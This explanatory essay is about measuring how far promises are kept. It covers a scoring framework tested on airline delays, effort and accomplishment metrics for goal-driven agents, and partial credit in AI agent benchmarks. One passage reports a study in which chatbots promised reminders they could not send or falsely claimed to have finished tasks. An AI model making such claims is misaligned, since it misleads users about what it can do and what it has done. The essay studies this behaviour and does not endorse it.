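A computer could search for the mapping with the highest score, which is also the one most favourable to the debtor. Simari and colleagues prove that deciding whether any mapping scores above a given number is NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem can be checked quickly, but no known method solves every problem of this kind in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof uses the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to a target. Suppose unlabelled loads of 3, 4, 8, 9 and 7 crates stand in the shop's yard,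 and the shop will accept only exactly ten crates for one promise. The loads of 3 and 7 fit, but each additional load doubles the number of combinations to consider. Even deciding whether the best score is above 0 is hard in this case.

No search is needed if the debtor says what each action is for. If the driver writes "for the shop's Tuesday order" on the delivery note, the mapping is fixed and computing the score takes a few multiplications. But the debtor can choose labels that favor itself. Suppose a carrier owes the shop two orders of ten crates each and has only ten crates. If it fills one order and ignores the other, its average is 0.5. If it brings five crates for each, its average is below 0.01 when the shop matches each order whole. A shop that urgently needs a few crates of each kind would have preferred the second plan. Simari and colleagues mention that both parties could instead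 agree on the purpose of each action when the debtor performs it.

### Eight airlines

Simari and colleagues tested the framework on records of over 117 million US flights from two decades. They treated each flight as a promise by the airline to arrive on time. A delay of up to 15 minutes had a distance of 0.1, up to 30 minutes 0.2, up to 45 minutes 0.8, up to an hour 2, and 90 minutes or more 10. The article gives no distance for delays between 60 and 90 minutes. A flight that landed 18 minutes late therefore scored 0.82. With γ at 0.99 and a unit of 30 days, a flight from January 1988 had a weight of about 0.086.

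Two predictors used the flights from 1988 to 2006 to forecast how eight airlines would score in 2007. The simpler one used an airline's discounted average up to 2006 as its forecast. The other fitted a straight line through the airline's yearly scores and extended it by a year.

| Airline | Past average | Linear trend | Actual score in 2007 | Error of average | Error of trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
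| A1 | 0.933 | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.009 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.922 | 0.911 | 0.877 | 0.045 | 0.034 |
| A3 | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.883 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| A4 | 0.942 | 0.936 | 0.935 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| A5 | 0.924 | 0.918 | 0.895 | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| A6 | 0.935 | 0.927 | 0.904 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| A7 | 0.934 | 0.926 | 0.899 | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| A8 | 0.923 | 0.907 | 0.908 | 0.015 | 0.001 |

The trend did at least as well as the past average for every airline, and better overall. Simari and colleagues write that the errors were under 0.03 in almost all cases. That is true of the trend, with one exception, but the past average had errors above 0.03 for four of the eight airlines. It was also too high for all eight.

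An error of 0.03 is about half the gap between the best and worst airlines of 2007, which was only 0.058. Both predictors correctly ranked A4 first, but the trend ranked A8 last, and A8 came third. A traveller choosing between the other airlines would have learned little from either predictor.

The score also depends on what the creditor cares about. With a harsher set of distances, the flight that was 18 minutes late scored 0.45. Simari and colleagues found that one airline got worse over the years when they counted late arrivals, but better when they counted late departures. They see it as a strength that each user can apply their own preferences. *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026) goes further and lets the promiser, the receiver and any third party who knows of the promise each make an assessment, which can be "kept", "not kept" or a spread over several outcomes. Because assessors can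 judge by different standards, a score of 0.9 from one shop needn't mean the same as 0.9 from another.

The score is also not a probability. An airline whose flights all arrive 15 minutes late scores 0.90, and so does one that is on time for nine flights in ten and more than 90 minutes late for the tenth. A passenger with a tight connection may prefer the second airline, while one who must avoid a long delay would choose the first. Simari and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't distinguish keeping some promises fully from keeping all of them partly. For the same reason, a shop deciding whether to hire a substitute shouldn't treat a carrier's score as the probability that the carrier will deliver.

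They also leave out some ways a debtor could improve its score. An airline that expects to land at 8:15 could promise to land at 9:00, but they assume the creditor wouldn't accept such a promise. They define distances only between actions of the same kind, so a carrier that delivers nothing and pays a generous refund still scores 0 for the delivery.

Finally, the framework considers what debtors did, not what they were able to do. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises that the debtor has no means of keeping, so there is no need to wait for the result. For example, a chatbot that runs only when its user writes may say "I will remind you tomorrow", although its software cannot send the reminder. The paper sorts replies into categories instead of grading them, and its checker needs only the reply and a description of the chatbot's tools. When four small open-weight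 models had no tools and no information about their own limits, they made an impossible promise or falsely claimed to have done the task in 45.9% of replies. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol was 4.4%, although that model also judged the replies.

### Results and effort

The degree of fulfilment measures partial results, not effort. A carrier that tries three roads but delivers nothing has a degree of fulfilment of 0, the same as a carrier whose van never left the depot, even if the first carrier honoured its promise in the good-faith sense.

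Researchers who design agents have measured the two separately, though for a different purpose. They wanted an agent with several unfinished goals to know which one to continue. In Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Completeness of Goals in BDI Agent Systems* (2014), the measure of effort is the share of resources the agent has used:

effort = the average, over all resources, of used / (used + still needed)

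The measure of accomplishment is the share of the goal's intended effects that the agent has achieved, counted from where it started:

accomplishment = the average, over all effects, of (now − start) / (target − start)

One example is a rover exploring Mars. After studying one rock, it has used one drill bit, 40 units of memory and 150 seconds. The remaining work will take at least another 120 units of memory and 480 seconds, and possibly no more drill bits. The effort is 49.6% if the work takes only this minimum, and 28.6% if it takes as much as the rover's plans allow for. Later, the rover has to find a target in a canyon and measure it. Once it has found the target, it has achieved one of the two effects, or 50%.

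The measure of effort can fall even when an agent has lost no progress. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) gives a longer version of the rover example, in which the rover's effort is 88.6%, based on the lower estimate of the work remaining. When the rover then decides to drill into the next rock instead of taking a thermal image, this figure drops to 58.3% because the job now needs a drill bit. The rover's accomplishment stays at 75%.

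Measuring progress by effort also gives credit for wasted work. Suppose one driver has been lost for three hours and is now an hour from the shop, while another is about to set off from an hour away. Measured in driving time, the lost driver has made 75% of the effort and the other none, but both will deliver their crates at the same time. Harland and colleagues note that an agent may use considerable resources and make little progress. Effort may help explain why a delivery failed, but it would be a poor basis for deciding how much of the delivery the carrier still owes.

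van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith (2012), in *Towards Reasoning with Partial Goal Satisfaction in Intelligent Agents*, first presented at a workshop in 2010, leave the choice of measure to the designer. Each goal has a "progress metric" and a value at which the goal counts as complete. The metric may be a benefit, such as the number of people brought to safety, or a cost, such as hours spent. They advise weighing the benefit still to come against its cost, which an agent can't do if its only metric is the cost.

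In one example, a police team has to close three roads after a chemical leak. The goal scores 20 if officers guard all three road blocks, 10 if all are in place but some are unguarded, and 0 otherwise. Two road blocks out of three therefore score 0, which makes sense if people can still drive in by the third road. Another goal earns points for partial progress. Two officers clearing a house have gained 4 of an expected 7 points after 25 minutes when their commander sends them to search the forest, where they can do more good.

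The commander may lower the team's own target in this way. A carrier may also privately lower its target to seven crates, but it still owes the shop ten unless the shop agrees to fewer. When the police team has too few officers for all its tasks, the commander likewise asks headquarters before giving up a road block, and headquarters sends a second team.

### Three unfinished jobs

The difference between effort, accomplishment and usefulness is easiest to see in jobs that stop partway. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

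| Job so far | Effort | Accomplishment | Use to the creditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A builder has finished 50 of a bridge's 100 metres, spent 8 million and needs another 2 million | 80% | 50% | Nobody can cross |
| Seven of ten crates are in the shop, and the van needs a second trip as long as the first | 50% | 70% | Seven crates to sell |
| A lawyer has spent 40 hours drafting and signing a court document and needs a minute to file it | Over 99% | 67% (drafted and signed, not filed) | None |

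Ranking the three jobs by effort puts them in the wrong order, with the crates last. Ranking them by accomplishment puts the crates first, but the unfiled document comes almost level with them. Describing the promised effect as the creditor would fixes this. If the promise is that traffic can cross the bridge, or that the court has the document, both jobs score 0% until the last step is done. In the framework of Simari and colleagues, the creditor can do this by assigning every unfinished bridge a very large distance from the promise. The crates need the same care, because seven may be as useless as none if they contain the parts of a single machine.

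Before the deadline, though, a score of 0 would be a bad guide to what to do next. The lawyer should file the document, and van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith point out that it rarely makes sense to stop when little work remains, especially if an unfinished job is worth nothing. The half-built bridge may also be valuable to a town that can hire another builder to finish it for 2 million, but the lawyer's 40 hours of work no longer help the client once the court has closed.

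Tests of AI agents face the same choice. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long computer tasks, uses an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task instead of pass or fail, because pass or fail gives the same score to an agent that did nothing useful and one that missed a final check. The result then depends partly on how the designer divides the task. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) defines four scores for web research tasks, and they can be applied to the crates. Suppose the job has two checkpoints, a signed delivery note (one step) and ten crates in the shop (ten steps), and the driver brings the signed note and seven crates.

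| Score | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every step correct, or nothing | Three crates missing | 0 |
| Share of checkpoints fully passed | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Share of all steps | 8 of 11 | 0.73 |
| Average share of each checkpoint | (1 + 0.7)/2 | 0.85 |

The last score is the highest because the delivery note counts for as much as all ten crates together.

Progress should also depend on the state of the world, not on how active the agent has been. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) counts a subgoal only if the recorded changes on the website support it, and lowers progress if the agent later undoes a correct step. By this rule, a driver who unloads seven crates and then takes two away has delivered five. *ProCredit* (2026), a method for training agents, scores progress and outcome separately. If an agent has to change one alarm on a phone and switch off two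 others, but leaves one of those two on, it gets credit for two checks out of three and an outcome reward of zero. A shop could likewise record in one column that the carrier violated its commitment and in another that seven crates came.
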